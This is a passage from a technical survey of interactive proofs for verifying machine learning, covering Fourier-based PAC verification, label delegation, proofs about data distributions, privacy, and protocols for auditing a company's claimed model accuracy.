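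Suppose the parity on some set $T$ has coefficient 0.1, so $f$ agrees with it on 55% of inputs. Comparing two labels of $f$ no longer works well, because each is wrong 45% of the time. The verifier instead replaces one of the two labels with a guess of the parity's value. It guesses this value at each of the 26 generating points and tries all $2^{26}$ combinations. The right combination gives the parity's exact value at every point of $H$, because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. For each position $i$, the verifier then compares these values with $f$'s labels at the same points with bit $i$ flipped. About 55% of the pairs differ if $i$ is in $T$, and about 55% match if it isn't, which is a reliable majority with 67 million pairs.

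Each combination of guesses adds a candidate set to the list, along with the set's complement in case $f$ mostly agrees with the opposite of a parity. The list is long, but with probability at least one half it contains every set with a large coefficient.

A lying prover can't tell which labels the verifier knows, because it sees only $H$, which looks the same whichever position the verifier flipped. If it lies about more than a fraction $\tau/4$ of the labels for some position, the verifier has picked that position with probability $1/n$, and one of the lies then falls on a known example with probability at least $\tau/4$. The verifier therefore rejects with probability at least $\tau/(4n)$ per round, or 1 in 4,000 here. If the prover lies about at most this fraction $\tau/4$ for every position, the result doesn't change, because a 55% majority loses at most 2.5 points.

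Repeating the round about $\frac{4n}{\tau}\log_2\frac1\delta$ times makes the total error at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 5\%$, this takes 17,300 rounds and 450,000 examples, and the honest prover has to answer about $10^{14}$ queries. This analysis is pessimistic. With 26 known labels in the right place, a prover with a lie rate of 2.5% lies about at least one of them at least 40% of the time, so about 1,100 rounds would be enough. The honest prover would still have to answer about $7 \times 10^{12}$ queries. All these numbers are polynomial in $n$ and $1/\tau$, but the protocol isn't practical.

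To verify the class of $t$-sparse functions, the verifier sets $\tau = \varepsilon/(4t)$ and obtains the list. It then estimates each listed coefficient from its own random examples and outputs the sum of the parities weighted by these estimates. Sets that don't belong on the list get weights near zero. Since the output can be any real number, the loss is the mean squared error. With high probability, the output's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best $t$-sparse function's. The output usually has more than $t$ nonzero coefficients, so the verifier is improper.

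### Removing the dependence on input length

In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Tom Gur and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed. Their verifier finds the $t$ largest coefficients, up to an error of $\varepsilon$, with probability at least 0.9. The number of random examples it needs is polynomial in $t/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the input length $n$. Finding the single largest coefficient to within 0.1 therefore takes a constant number of examples.

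In this protocol, the prover runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and sends the sets it finds. To check for omissions, the verifier randomly divides all $2^n$ sets into groups. The number of groups doesn't depend on $n$, but is large enough that two large coefficients are unlikely to share a group. For each group, the verifier estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients. If a group contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 7,500 of 0.01, the small ones make up three quarters of the sum of squares but only about 0.1% of the sum of fourth powers. The fourth root of that sum is therefore almost exactly 0.5. The prover must then name a set in the group with a coefficient of about that size.

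The sum of fourth powers is an average of products of four labels, which the verifier gets from the prover. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so the verifier can put one of its random examples in a random position and construct the other queries around it. A prover that falsifies one of $Q$ answers goes undetected with probability $1 - 1/Q$. The verifier repeats the test to make this unlikely, and the whole protocol takes on the order of $Q^2$ examples.

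Gur and colleagues apply the same method to two other classes:

- **Constant-depth circuits with parity gates.** These circuits have polynomial size and use AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates (the class AC⁰[2]). Learning them from random examples alone is a long-standing open problem, even when some circuit in the class makes no errors. With a prover, a quasi-polynomial number of examples is enough, meaning a number like $n^{\log n}$, and both parties run in quasi-polynomial time. The guarantee is weak, because the loss may exceed the best possible by a factor polynomial in $\log n$. If that factor were $(\log_2 n)^2$, then for $n = 1{,}000$ and a best loss of 1%, the model could err on 99% of inputs. The protocol also requires the best loss not to be negligibly small.
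- **Juntas.** A *$k$-junta* depends on only $k$ of the $n$ input bits. The verifier needs $2^k$ examples times a polynomial in $k/\varepsilon$, and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best junta. The honest prover needs about $k2^k\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, so the saving in data is at most a factor of about $\log n$. The prover also has to find the relevant bits. There are about $8 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose 5 bits out of 1,000.

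### When only the labels are expensive

A hospital may have a million unlabelled scans but can afford only a few hundred expert diagnoses. Goldwasser and colleagues propose *query delegation* for such cases. The verifier sends the prover a large random batch of unlabelled inputs and asks for the labels. It checks some of the prover's labels against a few of its own, and if they match, it trains a model on the whole batch. Companies that buy labels from crowd workers use a similar check when they mix in questions whose answers they know.

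A few of the prover's wrong labels may go undetected, so the training method must tolerate them. Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the batch is enough. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, each hypothesis's measured loss changes by at most $\eta$, so the chosen one is at most $2\eta$ worse than it would have been with correct labels. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the verifier can allow $\eta = \varepsilon/4 = 1.25\%$. If it hides about 240 examples whose labels it already knows in the batch, it can detect a higher rate of wrong labels with 95% confidence. This number is the same for any VC dimension, while learning a class with VC dimension 1,000 takes on the order of 400,000 labels.

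With query delegation, the verifier still has to train the model, so the method doesn't help with noisy parities, where training is the hard part. It also requires every input to have one fixed label that the prover can look up.

Even a few hundred labels can be too many if each requires an experiment. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them. With one prover, she needs on the order of 100 such experiments to keep the error to at most 1%. With two competing provers, at least one of them honest, she needs only one. Both provers label the same inputs. If they disagree anywhere, she tests one disputed input and uses all the labels from the prover that was right. Canetti and colleagues prove that random labelled examples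 don't allow this reduction, so she must be able to choose which input to test.

### Quantum provers

A quantum computer can find large Fourier coefficients without choosing inputs, if its training data come as quantum states that combine all labelled inputs. Measuring such a state after a simple operation succeeds half the time, and each successful measurement gives a set $S$ with probability $\hat f(S)^2$. A set with a coefficient of 0.3 therefore turns up in 9% of the successful measurements.

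*Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) shows how a client with an ordinary computer and random examples can check the result. The prover sends a list of all the sets with non-negligible coefficients, and the client estimates the sum of the squares of those coefficients. In the three-bit example, leaving out $\{1,3\}$ would reduce the sum from 1 to $\frac{7}{16}$. Noisy labels can bring the true total below 1, for example to $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for a parity with 10% random label errors, so the client must know roughly what the total is in advance. A few large coefficients must also account for most of the total, or the list would be too long.

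Without some such promise, the client could on its own detect a noisy parity, which would contradict the learning-parity-with-noise assumption. As in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, it could simulate a prover whose labels are coin tosses and use the protocol to test whether the real labels are coin tosses too. The simulation takes little computing time, because coin-toss labels have no structure to find. Knowing that the total is about 0.64 rules out coin-toss labels, whose total is 0. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol instead avoids the problem by giving each input a fixed label, so a simulated prover's made-up labels would contradict the client's hidden examples.

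Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, used this kind of simulation to derive a general limit for tasks where the verifier must distinguish one specified case from many others. If the verifier could simulate the honest prover's part in the specified case, the prover can't reduce the number of queries the verifier needs. For instance, consulting a prover that has random examples doesn't let a verifier limited to statistical queries detect a parity with fewer queries.

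Today's quantum computers also make errors. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises*, Ma, Su and Deng (2024) assume that each measured bit flips independently with a small probability. At a rate of 1%, a 1,000-bit result is free of errors only about once in 23,000 measurements. Their algorithm can still recover every set whose squared coefficient is at least 0.1, and the number of measurements it needs grows only as $\log n$. It reconstructs the sets one bit at a time and keeps the 20 most frequent beginnings at each step.

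### Inputs that are not uniform

The protocols based on Fourier coefficients assume that every input is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Flipping one bit of a medical record may make it implausible, for example by describing a pregnant man, and the hospital learns nothing about its patients from the label of such an input. The hidden examples would also stand out, since they would be the only plausible records among the queries.

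Query delegation doesn't have this restriction and works for any distribution from which the verifier can draw unlabelled inputs. Gur and colleagues' protocol for honest provers with unlimited computing power also allows any input distribution and needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ labelled examples. The verifier delegates the search for the hypothesis with the fewest errors, and the prover proves that it searched correctly. But the search may require trying every hypothesis in the class, which is infeasible for most classes of interest.

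The 2026 protocols by Bun and colleagues for intervals and rectangles allow any distribution, but they don't cover Fourier-sparse functions. A compromise is *testable verification*, which requires soundness for all distributions but requires the honest prover to succeed only on a stated one, such as the uniform distribution. Bun and colleagues proved their lower bound in this setting. If a buyer is wrong about her data's distribution, the protocol might reject, but she would be unlikely to accept a bad model.

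They construct a learning algorithm with this kind of guarantee for decision trees. It learns a tree from queries on uniformly random inputs, then tests whether any small tree's error rate would differ noticeably on the real inputs. If it finds none, the learned tree is also close to the best one for the real data. Since this is a learner and not a proof system, whoever runs it must be able to make the queries.

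## Can claims about an unknown distribution be verified?

Someone buying data rather than a model has no hypothesis to test and instead wants to know something about the distribution itself, such as how many different people a broker's records cover. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) defined interactive proofs for such claims. The data come from an unknown distribution $D$ over $N$ possible items. The prover may know $D$ completely, but the verifier can only draw random samples from it. If the claim is true, the verifier must accept with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest. If $D$ is at distance at least $\varepsilon$ from every distribution with the claimed property, the verifier must accept with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

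The verifier can check some claims without a prover. For example, it can estimate an average, such as a model's mean test score, from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, however large $N$ is. Other claims take few samples to check if the prover sends a long enough message. Suppose a broker claims that the records cover at most 500,000 of a million possible people. The broker can send a list of those people, and the verifier rejects the claim if a sample isn't on the list. If every list of 500,000 people misses at least 10% of the data, the verifier catches the false claim with probability 96% using 30 samples. Without a prover, it would need on the order of $N/\log N$ samples.

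Chiesa and Gur also give a one-message proof for every property. The prover sends a rounded description of $D$. The verifier checks that the description has the property, or nearly has it, and uses an identity test to compare the description with its own samples. This takes about $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ samples and a message of about $N \log N$ bits, which is a few megabytes for a million items but several terabytes for $10^{12}$ items.

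### Why uniformity still takes √N samples

When a prover describes a function, the verifier can check the description at a few random inputs. This doesn't work for a distribution, because one sample shows only that an item can occur, not how likely it is. Chiesa and Gur show that for some claims about distributions, no conversation with the prover can help.

Suppose the claim is that $D$ is uniform. When the claim is true, the honest prover knows nothing about $D$ that the verifier doesn't, because there is only one uniform distribution on $N$ items. The verifier can therefore simulate the honest prover, as in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound. The simulation may take a lot of computing time, but it needs no extra samples. The verifier then usually accepts uniform data, by completeness, and usually rejects data far from uniform, because soundness also covers the simulated prover. This gives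 a uniformity test that uses no prover, and any such test needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

Chiesa and Gur state this for one-message proofs, and the same argument covers conversations of any length. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) extended the bound to three other quantities: the *support size* (the number of items that occur), the entropy and the distance from uniform. For all three, it is enough to compare data that are uniform over all $N$ items with data that are uniform over an unknown half of them. The support size differs by a factor of two, the entropy differs by one bit, and the distance from uniform is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. As with the broker's records at the start, the verifier can't tell the two cases apart until it sees repeated items, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ samples.

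### Tagged samples

Estimating any of the three quantities without help takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples. Verifying them takes about $\sqrt{N}$ samples, which the long description already achieves. Herman and Rothblum reduced the communication and the verifier's running time to about $\sqrt{N}$ as well. Their protocol works for every *label-invariant* property, one that stays true when the items are renamed. "The data cover a million people" is label-invariant, but "most of the people live in cities" is not.

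Items with a probability above roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ appear repeatedly in the verifier's own samples, so it can estimate their probabilities alone. For the rest, the protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier draws about $\sqrt{N}$ samples and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover tags each sample with the approximate probability of that item.
3. The verifier draws a second batch, which it keeps secret, and counts how often the items with each tag turn up again. It rejects if a count doesn't fit the tag.
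4. The verifier computes the entropy that the tags imply, and the prover must show that the true entropy is no higher.

Together, the tags give a histogram of the whole distribution. If 30% of the samples have the tag $2/N$, then items with that probability make up about 30% of the total probability, so there must be about $0.15N$ of them. The verifier can use the histogram to compute the support size, the entropy or the distance from any label-invariant property.

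Step 3 catches a prover that makes all the items with some tag look rarer, or all of them look more common, than they are. It doesn't catch one that makes some of those items look rarer and others more common so that the errors cancel. Suppose the prover is a broker who claims that the records cover exactly a million people, all equally often. In fact, half of the records come from 333,333 people who each have a probability of 1.5 in a million, and the other half come from a million people who each have a probability of 0.5 in a million. If the broker tags every sample "one in a million", the average probability of a sampled person matches the tag, so the expected number of repeats is the same as if the claim were true.

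But the claimed entropy is then too low. Entropy is the average of $\log_2(1/D(x))$ over samples $x$, and by Jensen's inequality

$$H(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\log_2 \frac{1}{D(x)}\Big] \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[D(x)]} ,$$

with equality only if all the items that occur are equally likely. The count of repeats forces the prover to get the right side correct. In the example, the broker's claim implies an entropy of 19.93 bits, and the true entropy is 20.14 bits. Herman and Rothblum prove that the gap is always at least proportional to the square of the distance between the truth and the claim.

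In step 4, the verifier detects the gap with a game like the graph protocol. It draws 1,000 samples and uses a random hash function to compress the sequence to 20,000 bits. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover this hash or 20,000 random bits, and asks which it sent. If the broker's claim were true, there would be only about $2^{19{,}932}$ possible sequences. Their hashes would cover less than one in $2^{68}$ of the possible strings, so a prover with unlimited computing power could almost always tell a hash from random bits. The real data have about $2^{20{,}139}$ typical sequences, so the hash looks almost exactly like random bits and the prover can only guess.

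Two messages are enough for all of this, because the verifier can start a separate game for each possible value of the entropy and later use only the one that matches the tags. The $\sqrt{N}$ bound leaves out powers of $\log N$ and of the inverse error, which can be large. For example, verifying an entropy of about 20 bits to within 0.1 bits requires a histogram accurate to around half a percent.

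### How much work must the honest prover do?

Recognising the hashes takes the honest prover more than polynomial time. Herman and Rothblum (2023) removed this obstacle in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*. Their prover needs time and samples roughly proportional to $N$, and the verifier still needs about $\sqrt{N}$ of each.

In the new protocol, the verifier secretly mixes samples from the data with uniformly random items and asks the prover to tag them all. The random items let the verifier check how many items share a tag. Suppose the dishonest broker's records come from a list of two million possible people. If the records covered a million of them, about half of the random items would be people in the data. Because the records actually cover 1.33 million, about two thirds are. The prover can't hide the excess by tagging some of these people as absent,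 because it doesn't know which items the verifier drew from the data, and tagging one of those as absent would expose the lie.

An honest prover needs at least on the order of $N/\log N$ samples to prove claims about support size, entropy or distance from uniform. Anyone who had both parties' samples could run both programs and find out whether the claim was true, so the two parties together need at least as many samples as a tester working alone. The verifier draws only about $\sqrt{N}$ of these, so the prover must draw nearly all the rest. For testing whether a distribution is uniform, the verifier needs as many samples with a prover as without one, however much data the prover has.

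### What the verifier gains by keeping secrets

The protocols above rely on the verifier keeping secrets from the prover, such as which items came from the data. In a public-coin proof, the verifier may send only random bits that are independent of its samples. The prover sees these bits but not the samples. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that this restriction makes little difference to what ordinary interactive proofs can prove. For proofs about distributions, however, it can make an exponential difference.

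Chiesa and Gur's example is the claim that no two consecutive item numbers both occur in the data. The verifier draws a sample, secretly adds either 0 or 1 to its number, sends the result to the prover, and asks for the original. If the verifier sends 8 and the claim is true, at most one of 7 and 8 occurs, so the prover can tell which number was drawn. If both occur, the prover may have to guess. About $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough. In any public-coin proof of this claim, the number of samples times the number of bits exchanged must be at least about $\sqrt{N}$.

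More generally, that product can't be much smaller than the number of samples needed without a prover. The conversation in a public-coin proof doesn't depend on the samples, so a tester without a prover could reuse one set of samples to evaluate every possible conversation. It needs extra samples only to keep its error small enough across all of them.

*Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a public-coin protocol for every label-invariant property of a distribution over $N$ items, using about $N^{2/3}$ samples and as much communication. For a million items, that is 10,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for private coins, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether $N^{2/3}$ is necessary, since the known lower bounds don't rule out $\sqrt{N}$.

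For properties that are not label-invariant, a histogram is not enough. Herman and Rothblum have since found more efficient proofs for general properties too, but all of them require at least $\sqrt{N}$ samples. The prover can also avoid sending a full description by using an argument, which is sound only against efficient provers.

The verifier can do much better if it has more than random samples. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025), it can name two items and receive a random draw from the data restricted to those two. A few such draws show which item is more common, so the verifier doesn't have to wait for either to turn up by chance. For label-invariant properties, the number of queries and samples then grows only as a power of $\log N$. But the buyer would need a source for these draws that the seller can't manipulate.

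### Proving that data is far from uniform

A buyer who has to collect $\sqrt{N}$ samples of the data she is considering may not need to buy it. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, point out that she seldom wants to know that data is uniform anyway, since she could generate uniform data herself. A seller is more likely to claim that the data has some structure. The claim to verify is then that $D$ is *far* from uniform, and this takes a number of samples that doesn't depend on $N$. One round works as follows:

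1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it draws an item from the data, and on tails it picks one of the $N$ items uniformly at random. It sends the item to the prover.
2. The prover guesses the coin, and the verifier accepts if the guess is right.

The honest prover's best strategy is to guess heads if the item's probability in the data is at least $1/N$. Let $S$ be the set of such items and $U$ the uniform distribution. The prover is right with probability

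$$\tfrac12 D(S) + \tfrac12\big(1 - U(S)\big) = \frac{1 + D(S) - U(S)}{2} = \frac{1+d}{2},$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between $D$ and $U$. No other set makes $D(S) - U(S)$ larger, so no prover can do better. At distance 0.9 the success rate is 95%, and at distance 0.1 it is 55%.

This is the graph non-isomorphism protocol with the shuffled graphs replaced by data. Because the distance can now lie between 0 and 1, even an honest prover sometimes guesses wrong, so the verifier has to count the correct guesses. If it plays 20 rounds and accepts when at least 16 guesses are right, it accepts data at distance 0.9 with probability 99.7% and data at distance 0.1 with probability at most 1.9%. On average, 10 of the 20 items come from the data. Distinguishing a distance of 0.3 from 0.2 takes about 1,000 rounds for 95% confidence, because the success rates are closer, at 65% and 60%.

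Herman and Rothblum had already noted in 2022 that one round of this game takes a single sample. Canonne and colleagues made the reversed claim the main subject and extended it to others:

- **The data differs from a reference.** The uniform distribution can be replaced by any other distribution that the prover knows and the verifier can sample. The reference could be data that the buyer already owns, if she is willing to show it to the seller.
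- **Two features are related.** To imitate data in which they are independent, the verifier takes the first feature from one record and the second from another. The prover must tell such a pair from a real record, so a round takes two samples.
- **The data doesn't fit a simple pattern.** Suppose the claim is that the data is far from every distribution whose probabilities only decrease from one item to the next. The verifier first learns a good approximation from a small sample, as if the data did fit the pattern. If the approximation itself is far from the pattern, it accepts. Otherwise it plays the game with the approximation as the reference. For decreasing distributions, the number of samples grows only as $\log N$.

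The simulation argument doesn't apply to claims that a distribution is far from uniform, because many distributions fit that description. When such a claim is true, the verifier doesn't know which of these distributions it is sampling from, so it can't simulate the honest prover.

| Claim | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The data is uniform | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
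| The support size or entropy has a stated value | $N/\log N$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| At most $N/2$ items occur | $N/\log N$ | constant, with a list of the items |
| The data is far from uniform, not just slightly non-uniform | $N/\log N$ | constant |

These figures ignore constants, further logarithmic factors and the dependence on the error.

The claim in the last row can be nearly worthless, even though verifying it takes only a constant number of samples. A file that contains the same record a million times is almost as far from uniform as data can be. A buyer who wants to train a model usually wants variety, but verifying a claim that the data covers many different people still takes about $\sqrt{N}$ samples. Evidence that two features are related, or that the data differs from what she already has, seems more useful to her.

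The buyer also needs a few samples that the seller didn't pick. Canonne and colleagues suggest that the seller could commit to the dataset in advance and let her draw from it, which is easier to arrange for ten records than for thousands.

### Sellers who know only part of the distribution

The honest prover in the game knows every item's probability. *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, by Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum, studies a prover that has only samples, and fewer than $N$ of them. The verifier must accept if the distribution is at distance at least $\varepsilon$ from uniform and reject if it is uniform. For any $t$ up to $\sqrt{N}$, the verifier needs on the order of $t/\varepsilon^2$ samples and the honest prover needs about $N/t$, times a power of $1/\varepsilon$ and logarithmic factors, so the prover needs fewer samples when the verifier takes more.

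A simplified game in which the prover may pass illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there are $10^{12}$ possible items, the data is uniform over half of them, and the prover has $10^{10}$ samples, so it has seen about 2% of the items that occur. It guesses "data" when it has seen an item and passes otherwise. The probability that it has seen an item is 2% if the item comes from the data and 1% if the item is uniformly random, so two thirds of its guesses are right. If the data were uniform over all the items, no strategy could be right more than half the time on average. About 100 guesses are enough to distinguish the two cases. The prover makes them in about 6,700 rounds, which use about 3,300 samples from the data, while a verifier without a prover would need on the order of a million.

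Goldreich and colleagues prove a similar result for the claim that two unknown distributions differ. Here $t$ can now be as large as $N^{2/3}$, and the verifier needs about $t/\varepsilon^2$ samples while the prover needs about $N/\sqrt{t}$. At $t = N^{2/3}$, both need about $N^{2/3}$ samples, which is the best possible because the two together need at least as many samples as a tester without a prover.

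### Two sellers, and what the buyer learns

A buyer may want complementary datasets from two competing sellers, each of whom knows only their own data. In Canonne and colleagues' protocol, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the datasets, draws an item from it, and shows the item to both sellers. Each seller reports how probable the item is in their own data. The verifier guesses that the item came from the dataset with the higher reported probability, and accepts if the guess is correct. If both sellers report accurately, the guess is correct with probability $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the distance between the datasets. Lying can't raise this probability, because even someone who knew both distributions exactly couldn't guess better from one item.

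Having several provers doesn't help with every claim. If two provers claim that the same distribution is uniform, the verifier can simulate both conversations itself, so it still needs about $\sqrt{N}$ samples.

Sellers also want to reveal as little as possible before they are paid, but tagged samples let the buyer reconstruct the whole histogram. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. For distributions, Canonne and colleagues require that a simulator can produce transcripts almost indistinguishable from real ones without the prover, using about as many samples as the verifier does.

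The basic game passes this test if the prover is always right, because the verifier then gets back only its own coin toss. At distance 0.9 the prover is sometimes wrong, and its mistakes reveal which items are more common than average. Canonne and colleagues therefore have the verifier combine several samples into each challenge so that large distances move close to 1 and small ones close to 0. This works only if the smaller distance is less than the square of the larger, as with 0.1 and 0.9 but not 0.2 and 0.3.

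The guarantee also assumes that the buyer follows the protocol. In the basic game, a dishonest buyer could send a particular person's record instead of a random one and learn from the answer whether that person was over-represented in the data. Whether the proofs can withstand such buyers is an open problem. With two sellers, the protocol guarantees that neither learns more about the other's data than it could from a few samples. Full zero-knowledge has been proved only for datasets with no items in common.

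### Protecting the verifier's samples

The verifier may also need to keep its data private. A hospital that checks a claim about its patients with Herman and Rothblum's protocol has to send thousands of patient records to a prover it doesn't trust. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) study what such a verifier can do under *differential privacy*, which requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of transcripts by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a tiny constant $\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, not distance.

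Public-coin proofs are easy to adapt because the verifier's messages don't depend on its samples. Only the final decision to accept or reject can reveal anything about the samples, and a general method protects that decision using at most $1/\varepsilon$ times as many samples. For label-invariant properties, Du and colleagues adapt Herman's protocol with a smaller increase in samples, provided $\delta$ is allowed to be positive.

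Strong privacy can remove the advantage of private coins. If the verifier has $s$ samples, $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$, and $\delta$ is very small, any protocol with one question and one answer can be turned into a public-coin protocol that is almost as efficient. This is because privacy makes the verifier's question nearly independent of the particular samples it drew, so a prover that knows the distribution can use public random bits to work out a question the verifier might have sent. For 10,000 samples, this applies when $\varepsilon$ is around 0.01, so that one record changes probabilities by about 1%. Private coins do help when $\varepsilon$ is around $\log s$, but the privacy guarantee is then very weak, since one record can change a probability by a factor of thousands.

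The first version of the work, from April 2026, also included results on private arguments, which Du and colleagues withdrew in November because of an error. The revised version contains a private one-message proof that the features of a dataset are independent. Independence is the opposite of the claim that two features are related, and it can't be verified with a constant number of samples. When data is uniform over all combinations of features, the features are independent, so the lower bound for uniformity also applies to independence.

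## Can an auditor certify a model's test score cheaply?

The claim that a model is right 92% of the time is also a claim about a distribution, but it concerns only an average. An auditor can estimate an average without a prover, from about $1/g^2$ graded answers, where $g$ is the smallest difference she needs to detect. This is expensive if grading an answer takes an expert or an experiment. Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot answers 92% of patients' questions correctly, and a doctor has to grade each answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the company can do most of the grading even though the auditor doesn't trust it.

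Unlike the seller in PAC verification, the company doesn't have to show that no similar model could reach 99%, so the VC dimension doesn't matter. The auditor can certify a poor score the same way as a good one.

### Rechecking the company's grades

Neither party knows the exact accuracy, so the audit needs some tolerance. Suppose the auditor should accept if the true accuracy is within 1 percentage point of 92%, and reject if it is more than 3 points away. In between, either verdict is acceptable. The gap $g$ is the difference between the two limits, here 0.02. Leaving out constant factors, the simplest protocol works as follows:

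1. The auditor draws $1/g^2 = 2{,}500$ questions from real patients and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and returns a grade for every answer.
3. The auditor rejects if the reported score is more than 2 points from 92%.
4. Otherwise, she picks $1/g = 50$ of the questions at random, grades the model's answers herself, and rejects if any of her grades differs from the company's.

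Suppose the true accuracy is 88%. About 2,200 of the 2,500 answers are then right, but the company must report at least 2,250 to pass step 3. It therefore has to mark at least 50 wrong answers as right, without knowing which answers the auditor will recheck. She has a 64% chance of finding a false grade with her 50 rechecks, and would have a 95% chance with 150.

If the model's accuracy is just outside the permitted range, the company can pass by falsifying fewer grades, and the auditor needs more data. With Couteau and colleagues' sample size, about 74,000 questions and 600 rechecks keep the chance of certifying a false score below 10%, so the auditor grades fewer than 1% of the answers.

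Canetti and colleagues credit this split between $1/g^2$ and $1/g$ to earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues. It is essentially query delegation applied to a single model. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be much smaller. An auditor who grades far fewer than $1/g$ answers would probably miss the false grades. The two parties together must grade on the order of $1/g^2$ answers, because otherwise an auditor working alone could play both roles and estimate the score from less data than an estimate requires. Couteau and colleagues also prove that an honest company runs some risk of failing because of an unlucky sample, unless the parties evaluate a constant fraction of all possible inputs.

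In another version, the company sends only the number of right answers, and the auditor secretly picks one question. The company divides its total between the first and second halves of the list, and the auditor reveals which half contains her question. They repeat this with that half until one question remains, which takes about 12 rounds. If the company's total is 50 too high, the excess averages 0.02 per question, so the company's grade for the remaining question is false with probability at least 2%, however it divides the excess.

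### Real and generated questions

The company's help doesn't reduce the number of patients' questions that the auditor must collect. Suppose the model answers every question about common diseases correctly and every question about rare ones incorrectly, and anyone can tell the two kinds of question apart. The model's accuracy is then the share of questions about common diseases, and the company's grades add nothing to what the auditor can see for herself. If that share is 87%, the company can behave exactly as an honest company would if it were 91%. The auditor can detect the difference only from her own sample, which must contain on the order of $1/g^2$ questions.

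Claims close to 0% or 100% are an exception. If the company claims that its model never errs, one error refutes the claim, and an auditor who asks 150 questions has a 95% chance of finding an error if the true error rate is 2%. For other scores, the protocol is useful mainly when questions are cheap to collect and answers are expensive to grade.

The auditor doesn't need to collect the questions if a program generates them from random seeds that either party can choose. She sends a short description of 2,500 seeds, and the company generates and grades all the questions. She regenerates only the 50 or so that she rechecks. The version in which the company sends only totals is useful here because 2,500 separate grades would otherwise make up most of the communication.

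The seeds can also come from a public lottery held after the company has fixed its model and the grading rules. The company then needs to grade the answers only once, and any number of auditors can check the result. The same questions can be used for several scores. Ten scores need a sample only about 60% larger than one score does, although any score that requires a new human judgement adds grading work. Each auditor must keep secret which answers she will recheck until the company has committed to its grades.

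The certificate applies only to the generated questions. If the total variation distance between the generated and real questions is 1%, the model's accuracy on real questions differs by at most 1 point. But for a group that asks 5% of the generated questions, the same mismatch can change the group's accuracy by 20 points, because 1% of all questions is a fifth of that group's questions. The protocol doesn't measure this distance, and measuring it may take a lot of real data.

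### When the company and the auditor grade differently

Two doctors may honestly disagree about an answer. If they disagree on 0.5% of answers and a single disagreement is enough for rejection, an honest company has a 53% chance of failing an audit with 150 rechecks. The auditor therefore has to count disagreements and tolerate some.

Let $\kappa$ be the *mean mismatch*, an upper limit on the average difference between the two parties' scores for the same output. For right-or-wrong grades, it limits the fraction of answers on which they disagree. If the company is honest, the auditor finds a disagreement rate of at most about $\kappa$. If the claim is false by more than the gap allows, honest disagreement can hide up to $\kappa$ of the discrepancy, so she finds a rate of at least about $g - \kappa$. The gap she can use is the difference between these rates,

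$$\eta = g - 2\kappa .$$

Couteau and colleagues' protocol requires on the order of $1/\eta^2$ evaluations by the company and $g/\eta^2$ by the auditor, where $\eta$ is the usable gap. For $g = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 0.005$, $\eta$ is 0.01, so the company needs about 10,000 evaluations and the auditor about 200. Both counts are four times what they would be without disagreement.

The constants matter because 200 rechecks would find about one disagreement if the company is honest and three if it is dishonest, too small a difference to rely on. With 1,000 rechecks, the numbers would be about 5 and 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart if the sample is representative. The proof uses much more conservative numbers, about 1.75 million questions and 26,000 rechecks for an error probability of 5%.

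At $\kappa = 1\%$, disagreement between the evaluators can cancel out a gap of 2 points. Couteau and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong grades, no protocol works when $g$ is below $2\kappa$. Suppose the auditor's doctor would give the model 90%. If the company's doctor may disagree on 1% of answers, the company's doctor could give any score from 89% to 91%, and the auditor can't find out which score it would be. This is a severe limit for disputed judgements, such as whether an output is harmful. If the evaluators may disagree on 10% of outputs, the gap has to be more than 20 points.

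The protocol also doesn't test whether the assumed value of $\kappa$ is right. If that value is too low, the auditor may accept a false claim about the company's score. But the accepted claim will still be fairly close to the score her own doctor would have given, because a large difference would have produced too many disagreements.

Ratings on a scale need a slightly different method, since two evaluators may differ a little on almost every output. Couteau and colleagues give a variant in which the auditor ignores differences up to a fixed size. If ratings run from 0 to 1, the evaluators never differ by more than 0.1, and $g$ is 0.21, then the variant reduces the auditor's evaluations from about 2,100 to 100, ignoring constants.

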